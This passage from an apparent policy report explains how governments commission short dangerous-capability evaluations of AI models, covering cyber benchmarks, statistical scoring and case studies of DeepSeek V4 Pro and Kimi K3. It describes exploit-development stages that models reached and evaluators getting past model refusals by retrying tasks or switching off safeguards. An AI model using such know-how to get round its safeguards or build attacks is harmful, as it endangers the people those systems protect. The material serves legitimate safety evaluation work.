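Feedback on a draft is harder to judge. If a hospital security specialist notices that the report describes the network incorrectly, the contractor should correct the description. If an official wants to exclude two successes because they look unrealistic, the contractor should check whether the plan already ruled out that kind of success. It also helps to ask whether the official would have wanted the same change if the score had gone the other way. The contractor can note a fair criticism in the report without removing the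 successes from the count.

The ministry also remains free to make its own decision. It might get three successes, which is above its threshold, and still not send the warning because hospitals have just fixed the relevant weakness. It should then record that reason and leave the contractor's result unchanged, since the contractor was evaluating only the model.

### Conflicts of interest

UK AISI argues that outside evaluations gain legitimacy from being independent, including "in choosing which risks to evaluate for". A commissioned contractor largely gives up that choice. It may test very well whether a model can move through a hospital network, while believing that phishing is a greater danger. It may also hesitate to criticise the client's question if it hopes to win the next contract.

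Working for AI developers creates another conflict of interest. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) has worked for the British government and says that multiple leading AI labs use its evaluation platform. These ties do not show that it has softened any result. A company that sells security tests could also benefit from making models look dangerous.

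The developer may have already run the same tests. If so, the government would be paying to repeat them, and the developer might have adjusted its model with those tasks in mind. Before treating the result as independent evidence, officials should ask which developers have seen the tasks.

Developers can also influence an evaluation by controlling access to the model, because an evaluator who expects to need access again has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. The EU may become less dependent on developers' goodwill. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft rules that cover access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. The voluntary British and American agreements give those governments no comparable right.

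There are few specialists, so it is difficult to keep reviewers independent of the organisations they review, even when the clients are public bodies. SecureBio, which develops biological tests, has won contracts from both CAISI and the European Commission (SecureBio, 2026). Its European consortium includes SaferAI, which DSIT (2025) had hired to review AISI's methods four months before SecureBio announced the European contract. A reviewer could easily be assessing a current partner or a future client, although these overlaps are not evidence of bias.

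### How close the client and contractor should be

Working closely can make the test more relevant. Thurnherr and colleagues note that joint development gives a government specialist skills and easier oversight, and can still allow it to use classified information. In the hospital case, intelligence officers might know from a secret source that the gang lacks network specialists. A contractor without that information could reasonably spend all ten days testing phishing instead.

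Close collaboration can also save time. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that when harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the quickest actor or combination of actors should develop one. A contractor that already works with leading developers may be the quickest because it knows the models and has suitable tests ready. A government may therefore have reason to hire such a contractor despite the conflict of interest those ties create.

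The argument for keeping the contractor at a distance from the client is that people who helped choose the question are less likely to notice that it was the wrong one. Secret threat information makes this worse because outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Even the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), sees methodological independence as a benefit of outside assessments. The contractor loses much of that independence if the client helps interpret every attempt.

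The best compromise is for officials and contractors to work closely before the first attempt and keep more distance afterwards. They need to share what they know about the threat while they design the test. During the attempts, officials mainly need to hear about delays, safety problems and proposed changes, and can wait for the scores.

Fixing the plan in advance helps enforce this. The parties can give a dated copy to someone outside the project, who can later check whether they changed the threshold. This takes little time, but it doesn't help if the plan tests the wrong capability.

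The contractor can also quickly disclose its interests by listing its paid work for AI developers, any investments in them and any developers that have used its tests. The client can then choose another supplier or assign a separate team. If no alternative is available before the release, readers at least know about the conflict.

Separate review can catch more if the office under review does not choose the reviewer. The reviewer can examine a range and its threshold months before a model arrives, so only the changes and results have to be checked under time pressure. If the threat information is secret, the reviewer needs a security clearance.

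Changing who pays for evaluations is a slower remedy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Evaluators would then depend less on a single developer for money, though the forum belongs to the companies whose models need testing. The fund would not help when the pressure comes from a government client.

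Publication offers some protection against this. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default, while the Canadian institute accepts that evaluators must withhold dangerous details. The hospital ministry could publish its question, its threshold and every change to the plan without revealing how the agent broke in.

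## Choosing benchmarks for a short evaluation

With only a week or two to answer the agreed question, the client and the contractor mostly have to choose from existing benchmarks. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. However, the choice of benchmark can change which model looks more dangerous. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved slightly more hard CTFs than Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access (71% against 66%). Mythos Preview scored much higher on a benchmark of browser exploits (57% against 41%).

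### Six criteria and their conflicts

A good benchmark for a short evaluation has:

- relevance to the threat, so that the tasks require the skill an attacker would need
- room above current scores, so that a better model can get a better result
- no leakage, meaning that the model has not trained on the tasks or their solutions
- existing scores for comparison models, ideally with the same scaffold and token budget
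- reliable automatic grading
- software that evaluators can run today, at a known cost

Few benchmarks have all six. The hardest ones tend to be the newest, so few older models have scores on them. When CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it used two cyber benchmarks, Cybench (a set of CTFs) and CVE-Bench (a set of known flaws in web applications). GPT-5 already solved 73.5% of Cybench. By April 2026, CAISI had moved to a harder set of CTFs for its main results, though its later statistical comparisons still use the old scores.

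Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that benchmarks the best models have nearly mastered can still be used to confirm that a model has reached a known level, or to compare smaller models. An official who wants to know whether a free model has caught up with last year's best closed model may learn more from an old benchmark with scores for many models than from a new one with scores for only three.

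Tasks that experts consider difficult may not leave models room to improve. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, question writers' difficulty ratings for a science benchmark were weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 models. Running a few existing models on the tasks well before an important release is safer than relying on expert judgment.

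Automatic grading can also conflict with relevance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour tasks that a machine can easily score. This is less of a problem for cyber tests than for most, since a program can check whether an agent stole a file. But it is much harder to write a program that judges whether a phishing email would fool a nurse or whether an intruder chose a sensible target. The network advises evaluators to inspect tasks by hand and compare the grader's decisions with human judgements on a representative sample, both of which they can do before they get access to a model.

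### ExploitBench

ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Chrome, Edge and other software. CAISI has adopted it, and UK AISI and CAISI used it to evaluate Kimi K3.

The agent gets the vulnerable source code, working copies of the engine and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool call, to build the most powerful exploit it can. A real attacker who studies a security update before all users have installed it is in the same position.

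The 16 flags in ExploitBench are steps for the agent to demonstrate, rather than secret strings. The table groups them by stage. The last two columns show on how many of the 41 vulnerabilities each model earned at least one flag in that stage, in its best of three runs without coaching.

| Stage | Flags | What the agent must do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Run the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 |
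| Trigger it | 3 | Make the vulnerable version fail where the patched one does not | 37 | 27 |
| Corrupt memory | 4 | Find, forge, read or write data inside V8's sandbox, which confines the damage | 35 | 13 |
| Escape the sandbox | 5 | Locate, read or write memory elsewhere in the program | 21 | 2 |
| Redirect the program | 1 | Send execution to an address the agent did not know in advance | 18 | 1 |
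| Run its own code | 1 | Carry out an action of the agent's choosing | 18 | 0 |

Programs grade every step. For example, the grader tests whether an exploit can read memory by hiding a random number at some address and checking whether the exploit returns it. The grader runs three rounds with memory arranged differently each time and gives credit only if the exploit succeeds in all three. Agents submitted 429 exploits containing fixed memory addresses, and none received credit. The rule also undercounts exploits that work only some of the time.

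The benchmark is practical at short notice if the evaluators have already installed it, which takes considerable work because each of the 41 environments takes up about 80 GB. With enough simultaneous access to the models, one configuration can finish in a few hours. A run cost $204 on average for Mythos Preview and 77 cents for the cheapest model, so three runs on every vulnerability would cost about $25,000 and $95 respectively.

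CAISI runs its own version and reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures. This percentage is easy to misread. If all 16 flags apply to every vulnerability, a model that only reaches the faulty code each time scores 12.5%, although Lee and Brumley consider this step mostly a matter of reading the patch. The percentage also doesn't show how often a model ran its own code, which is the most important result. One model may have done so on several vulnerabilities, while another reached the same percentage by capturing many lower flags. A report to officials should therefore give the number of full exploits beside the percentage.

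The benchmark does not test whether an agent can find unknown flaws, because the patch shows it where to look. It also does not test whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of V8, evade security software or maintain access to the computer. It omits movement through a network, so it would be a poor choice for the hospital ministry. It would suit an office deciding how quickly government staff must install browser updates.

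Some solutions may also have leaked into training data. The vulnerabilities date from 2024 or later, and some have public write-ups. Because the memory layout changes, an exploit copied with its addresses will fail, but a model may still benefit from having read about the technique. Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. They have also published the benchmark's code and the transcripts from publicly available models, which lets outsiders check the results but could also add this material to the next model's training data.

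### CTF-Archive-Diamond

CAISI built its other main cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from 285 difficult challenges on a platform developed by Arizona State University. Old contest challenges are hard to reuse because someone has to rebuild the machines and software they ran on. *CTF Archive* (2025) describes how the platform avoids this work by preserving hundreds of challenges from more than a decade of contests in ready-to-run environments.

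The large number of tasks makes the score fairly precise. In CAISI's July results, the standard error was about three percentage points for a model that solved roughly half the tasks. Grading is as simple as for any CTF.

These capture-the-flag tasks are puzzles designed to have a solution. A high score shows that a model can solve difficult security problems in many separate exercises, but not that it can find a flaw in heavily tested commercial software, link break-ins across a network or avoid detection. Scoring is pass-or-fail, so an agent that stops just short of the flag gets no credit.

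Leakage is a bigger concern than with ExploitBench because many of the contests are old. pwn.college's *CTF Archive* page links to a public code repository and invites anyone to analyse the challenges, and contestants often publish their solutions. Evaluators could compare a model's results on contests held before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop on the later contests would suggest leakage, although those may simply be harder.

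### Public and held-out tests

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, find its broken tasks and compare scores. Evaluators can also reproduce a published result to check that they have set up a new model correctly. But developers can train on the tasks, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting web pages that contain the answers.

A held-out benchmark greatly reduces this risk, but its owner has to run every comparison model and persuade others that the tasks are sound. A new programme at NIST tests volunteered models on data it does not release. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it does not yet cover cyberattacks.

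Testing a model can leak private tasks. If evaluators query a closed model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the tasks. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or study them, but the evaluators would struggle to verify that it complied. If the model is open-weight, evaluators can avoid this problem by running it on computers they control.

Irregular has tried a different way of keeping answers out of the training data. In its FrontierCyber benchmark, agents attack real phones, databases and other systems without planted flaws, so there may be no published solution to memorize. Irregular sets the agent's starting point and its goal, such as reading a protected file, and leaves the agent to find a route.

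The drawback is that results from different dates are harder to compare. When an agent finds a new flaw, Irregular reports it to the maker of the affected product, and the discovery can later become public. A model tested in September may therefore have an easier task than one tested in June, even on identical software. Irregular says that comparisons must use models tested at the same time. A short evaluation therefore has to rerun every comparison model in the same week as the new one, and its budget has to cover those runs.

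When there is time for two benchmarks, a public one with many existing scores and a held-out one make a good pair. If a model does much better on the public benchmark, evaluators should suspect leakage but also consider whether the two benchmarks require different skills.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used both public and held-out tests when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026. It published the results on 1 May. The evaluation covered five domains with nine benchmarks, two of which CAISI described as held-out and uncontaminated. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating programs between programming languages. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's abstract reasoning test. A few outside organisations may have seen that part.

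| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
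| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |

On DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro seemed about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI combined each model's results into one score, compared the scores with release dates, and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI still judged V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

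Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro roughly matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, but trailed it by 14 to 17 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report did not include those three. This is not necessarily cherry-picking, since DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The mathematics scores are so close to 100% that they barely distinguish the models.

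The gap does not prove that DeepSeek trained on public tests. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose tasks come from a public archive. The model may be weaker at long tasks with tools and at unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

CAISI's technical set-up could have contributed. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out configuration errors. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so a matching score is weak evidence that the scaffold suited V4 Pro on the longer tasks. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget.

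CAISI fixed the suite in advance, but the chart it used to illustrate the disagreement with DeepSeek shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags, so the full table is a fairer guide.

Later estimates of how far Chinese models lag are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and a Mozilla estimate of three to six months for open-weight models generally. These estimates cover different models and use different methods, so they make an eight-month lag plausible but don't confirm it.

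### Private tasks and one price comparison

Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, inspect its tasks or look for faulty grading. This is a serious limitation because CAISI's estimate depends heavily on the two held-out benchmarks, which outsiders cannot fully examine. On the other seven, V4 Pro leads Opus 4.6 on four and trails on three, so a reader with only those scores might well accept DeepSeek's claim.

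CAISI still has a good reason to use private tasks, because it wants tests that the models have not trained on. ARC-AGI-2 also comes from an outside foundation, so CAISI did not control all the private evidence. PortBench needs more supporting evidence. CAISI promised a detailed description in May, but its July report on GLM-5.2 contained only two sentences about the benchmark. Without releasing the whole set, CAISI could publish the number of tasks and a few retired examples, and let UK AISI rerun the rest.

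CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI left out PortBench because the cost comparison method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

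Choosing a model of similar ability makes sense, because a low price doesn't help if the model cannot do the work. The price filter also made the comparison harder for DeepSeek by removing the expensive American models. The result supports a claim that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American rival, but it does not show how V4 Pro compares with American models in general.

The bigger problem for a security official is that CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. Each model scored 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so at most about a third of the tasks could enter the cyber comparison. An attacker also pays for failed attempts, so the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes would be more useful for judging the threat.

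### How item response theory combines the results

CAISI's single score comes from a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. The equation is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, it is 73%, and if difficulty exceeds ability by 2, it is 12%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures.

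This lets evaluators combine benchmarks even if some models have not taken all of them. Suppose an old model took Cybench, a new one took CTF-Archive-Diamond, and several others took both. The scores of the models that took both show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts the old and new models on a common scale. CAISI's chart for the V4 Pro evaluation used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of the five domains and for each benchmark within a domain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a related approach, which estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks.

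CAISI converts θ into points, much like a chess rating. A difference of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and Opus 4.6 has 999. With a lead of 261 points, GPT-5.5 should have about 4.5 times the odds of solving a task (10^(261/400)). On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 82% of the time.

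Their actual scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond give a smaller ratio. GPT-5.5 solved 71%, so its odds are 71/29, or 2.45. Opus 4.6 solved 46%, so its odds are 46/54, or 0.85. The ratio of these odds is about 2.9.

One reason for the difference is that the 4.5 is GPT-5.5's lead across five domains, and its lead in cyber could be smaller than elsewhere. The other reason is that averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the ratio. The table shows this for two imaginary models on a benchmark of half easy and half hard tasks. The stronger model's odds of success are exactly 4.5 times the weaker model's on every task.

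| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average score | Odds from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Stronger model | 97.6% | 33.3% | 65.5% | 1.9 |
| Odds ratio | 4.5 | 4.5 | | 1.9 |

The stronger model has little room to improve on the easy tasks, so its advantage looks smaller in the average. This effect probably accounts for much of the difference between 4.5 and 2.9. Among the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, the same calculation gives a ratio above 4.5 on only two, both mathematics contests with scores close to 100%. Chance also matters, because CAISI's margins of error, if independent, give a range of about 3.6 to 5.6 for the ratio from the overall scores.

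An official who wants to know how many of the CTFs each model solved should use the 71% and 46%. The points are better for comparing models that took different tests, but they measure more than cyber ability.

The equation can also fill in missing scores. If a model has not attempted three tasks and the equation gives it chances of 73%, 50% and 12% of solving them, evaluators can add 1.35 expected successes to its total. CAISI used item response theory this way to estimate V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the tasks. It did not publish how many tasks V4 Pro attempted or why the others were skipped. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a method for filling gaps must account for why the results are missing. If the skipped tasks were the ones on which the agent kept crashing, for instance, the estimate would probably be too high. Because the evaluation's only cyber result is partly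 a prediction, an official should give it less weight than the measured scores beside it.

Putting every model on one scale also assumes that a single kind of ability explains success in all domains. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions this assumption and fits four abilities instead, partly because some tasks are trivial for people but hard for models. The assumption matters for security because a model's cyber ability can differ from its overall ability. When CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber, it found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026, while its overall ability matched one from December 2025. A commissioning body concerned about cyberattacks should ask for a separate cyber scale.

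The small number of models is another weakness. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams. In simulations under 18,000 conditions, based on six widely used benchmarks, they found that some standard ways of fitting the equations became impractical with large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. CAISI's 35 models are few by exam standards. CAISI uses the simplest version of the equation, with only one number to estimate per task. This should help, but close rankings still deserve caution.

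For short evaluations, the method may be most useful for reducing the number of tasks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites work by Kipnis and colleagues that cut six benchmarks to less than 3% of their original 28,632 questions, and a study by Spagliardi and colleagues that recovered full rankings of models at a cost at least 80% lower. Evaluators could prepare a shortened benchmark before a release and run it on the first day. It would be less reliable for a model with an unusual mix of strengths, because the tasks are chosen based on how earlier models performed. Evaluators should therefore run the full set if a result is surprising.

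## Model access, elicitation and the number of attempts

A well-chosen benchmark can still give a misleading score if evaluators run it on the wrong version of a model, stop the agent too early or allow it too few attempts. Most of these mistakes lower the score, so they make a model look safer than it is.

### What evaluators need from the developer

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to a model from information about it and from the time evaluators have to test it. They divide model access by depth:

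- With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. The developer may also supply a version without refusal training, show the model's full reasoning, or let evaluators switch off classifiers.
- With grey-box access, evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next token, and can train it further on their own data.
- With white-box access, evaluators can see and change all the internal calculations and choose the training method.

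Information about the model covers its training data, the developer's own test results, the set-up in which the public will use it, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access and information into three access levels. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, might suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

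Evaluators rarely get much time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests.

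Deeper access may partly make up for a short deadline, because evaluators can use token probabilities to reduce random variation in results. This works best when the answer is short. An agent may take hundreds of actions before it reaches a flag, and the probability of its next word is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. For a one-week cyber evaluation, access to a version of the model without refusal training and to the model's reasoning is probably more useful. Both count as black-box access, so a commissioning body should ask exactly what the evaluators received and not rely on the access level alone.

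The evaluators also have to check their own set-up before the first attempt. The table lists the main checks. The quick tests in its last column are suggestions, not an established standard.

| Check | What can go wrong | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer releases a more capable version than the one tested | Get a fixed identifier and save it with every attempt |
| Safeguards | Refusals look like failures | Search a few transcripts for refusals and blocked output |
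| Reasoning setting | The model thinks less than it could before it acts | Use the highest setting, or the one behind the developer's published scores |
| Scaffold | The agent forgets its earlier work or cannot use a tool | Run one easy task and one very long one from start to finish |
| Hosting | Another company's servers run a compressed or badly configured copy | Compare a few answers with the developer's own service |
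| Rate limits and timeouts | Attempts stall or stop early | Start as many attempts at once as the plan requires |

Results can depend heavily on which version of a model is tested. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's cyber ranges (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). A report that gave only the name "Mythos Preview" would hide this difference.

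Evaluators can easily get past occasional refusals by repeating the task, but this would not work on a model that refuses every time. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI repeated those tasks a few times until the model complied.

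A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold needs a way to handle long attempts. In their main experiments, McFadyen and colleagues had the scaffold replace the older part of the record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Without this, an agent would reach the model's text limit long before it had used a budget of many millions of tokens. The researchers also reran every attempt in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes, so that a slow server did not count as a failure.

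Evaluators should know the provider's rate limits before anyone sets a deadline. A scaffold usually sends the record of the attempt back to the model with every call, and the repeated text counts against the token budget each time. If the average call processes 100,000 tokens and takes a minute, an attempt with a budget of 100 million tokens needs 1,000 calls, or about 17 hours. Evaluators can run ten such attempts at once only if the provider allows them a million tokens a minute.

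### Reproducing the developer's score

CAISI can detect a faulty set-up by running a benchmark for which the developer has published a score. If its own score is much lower, it looks for a mistake. It ran this check on DeepSeek V4 Pro using GPQA-Diamond.

The method catches large faults, such as a wrong prompt format or a server that cuts answers short, but it is less sensitive to small ones. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. A fault that lowers the score by two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

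Multiple-choice questions do not test the scaffold, so a cyber evaluation would do better to reproduce the developer's score on a benchmark where the model works at a command line. This takes longer, and if the developer has not published its scaffold, evaluators cannot tell whether a lower score comes from their own mistake or from the developer's better software. They also need to know the developer's reasoning setting. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot AI's published scores for the model all come from its maximum setting, so evaluators who used a lower one should expect a lower score.

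### Why a failure proves little

An agent that captures a flag as intended has shown that it can solve the task, but failure doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks the skill. The agent may have had bad luck, been stopped by a refusal, lost track of its work or run out of tokens. Running out of tokens has become a much more common explanation.

Until recently, evaluators lost little by stopping an agent early, because most models got stuck and further tokens didn't help. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026) describes tests by AISI and Irregular of whether this was still true of models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models kept improving for longer than the older ones and could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

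About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million. That is only five or six tasks in a suite of around 70, but they are hard tasks, which matter most to an official deciding whether to issue a warning.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model might solve 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, gaining roughly five more points would take 100 million tokens per attempt, and another five would take 200 million. The pattern must end at some point, but testing with a fixed budget doesn't show where.

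AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) shows the effect even more clearly. AISI estimated the best models' time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the same models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. An official who saw only the first number would have badly underestimated the models.

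AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens to do a task that takes a human one minute, millions for a task that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. Lowering the token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can when it runs an exploit and sees whether it succeeds. AISI's cyber agents had some help checking their work, because the scaffold told them whether they had completed the task. Attackers often get the same information, for example when they try a stolen password and see whether it works.

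A limited token budget may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts absolute scores. AISI first compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models at 2.5 million tokens per task. When it raised the budget to 50 million and used more tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American ones. But newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so comparisons won't always hold as the budget rises. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range, which would show whether the gap between them grows with the budget.

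### The assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI had limited access to Kimi K3 and only a week between its release on 16 July 2026 and their report on 23 July. They ran only some of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe. Mowshowitz reported that early users found the model slow and hard to access. Slow or unreliable access would have made long attempts difficult, though the institutes did not give this as their reason.

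The table combines their results with the American ExploitBench average and GLM-5.2's code execution result from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Vulnerabilities on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
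| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | not reported | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's score of 32% on ExploitBench represents less than a third of the progress towards a working attack. If all 16 flags apply to every vulnerability, Kimi K3 earned an average of about five per vulnerability. A model can earn five by reaching and triggering the flaw, before it gains any control over memory. Kimi K3 may not have earned those same five each time, but the average is consistent with its failure to run its own code on any of the 41 vulnerabilities.

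The average of 17 steps includes the one attempt that completed all 32. The ten attempts completed 170 steps in total, so the other nine completed 138, or about 15 each. A typical attempt stopped just before halfway.

Refusals probably explain little of the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the range.

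UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a scale of overall cyber capability, using the method based on item response theory. They had only its ExploitBench results, while the other models' positions rest on more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity, so they gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. That margin may still be too narrow for a model that is bad at browser exploits and better at moving through a network.

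#### The update and the released weights

UK AISI and CAISI updated the assessment on 12 August without saying what they had changed. The Decoder's account of the July version gives the same main results, including the ExploitBench scores, the lack of code execution, the average of 17 steps and the single completion. The update therefore did not change the main results, although it may have corrected details or wording.

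By then Moonshot AI had published the model's weights for anyone to download, along with a technical report and some of its software for running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. AISI had announced in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. In late October, AISI's list of publications still did not include this evaluation.

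The July assessment came at the right time for a warning, but it describes the model before anyone could modify it. This leaves a serious gap in the public evidence. With the weights, evaluators could run the full set of tests on their own computers. They could also remove any safeguards and train the model further on cyber tasks, as attackers can.

#### Did the institutes get the best out of the model?

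In its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI writes that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability" because it made no special effort to adapt the set-up to them. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way, so the joint assessment may well slightly underestimate that model's capability too.

Kimi K3 also appears to use unusually many tokens, according to both Mowshowitz and Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*. On a range with a 100-million-token limit, a model that writes at length before each action gets fewer actions than a concise one. Neither source tested Kimi K3 on the range, and Semafor considered it much worse than the best models at finding vulnerabilities anyway.

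The token limit could have lowered the 17-step result, but it is a less convincing explanation for the failure to run code on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The original ExploitBench limits turns, not tokens, so a model can think at length without losing turns. But CAISI runs its own version and may have set different limits. The Decoder suggests instead that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's models, whose safeguards block advanced attacks, so the training data would have contained few such attacks. This is speculation, but if it is correct, Kimi K3 would really be worse at exploits, and better elicitation would close only part of the gap.

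The institutes could test the effect of the token limit by using existing records to plot steps completed against tokens used in each attempt. If Kimi K3 was still advancing near 100 million tokens, the limit held it back. If it had been stuck on the same step since 40 million, more tokens alone would probably not have helped. AISI published this kind of plot for GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

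### What ten attempts can show

Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts, so the best estimate of its success rate is 10%. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from that estimate. The exact method, a standard way to calculate the interval, excludes a rate if it would give less than a 2.5% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, or less than a 2.5% chance of at most one.

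For one success in ten attempts, the upper limit is the rate p at which one success or none would be just that unlikely:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025

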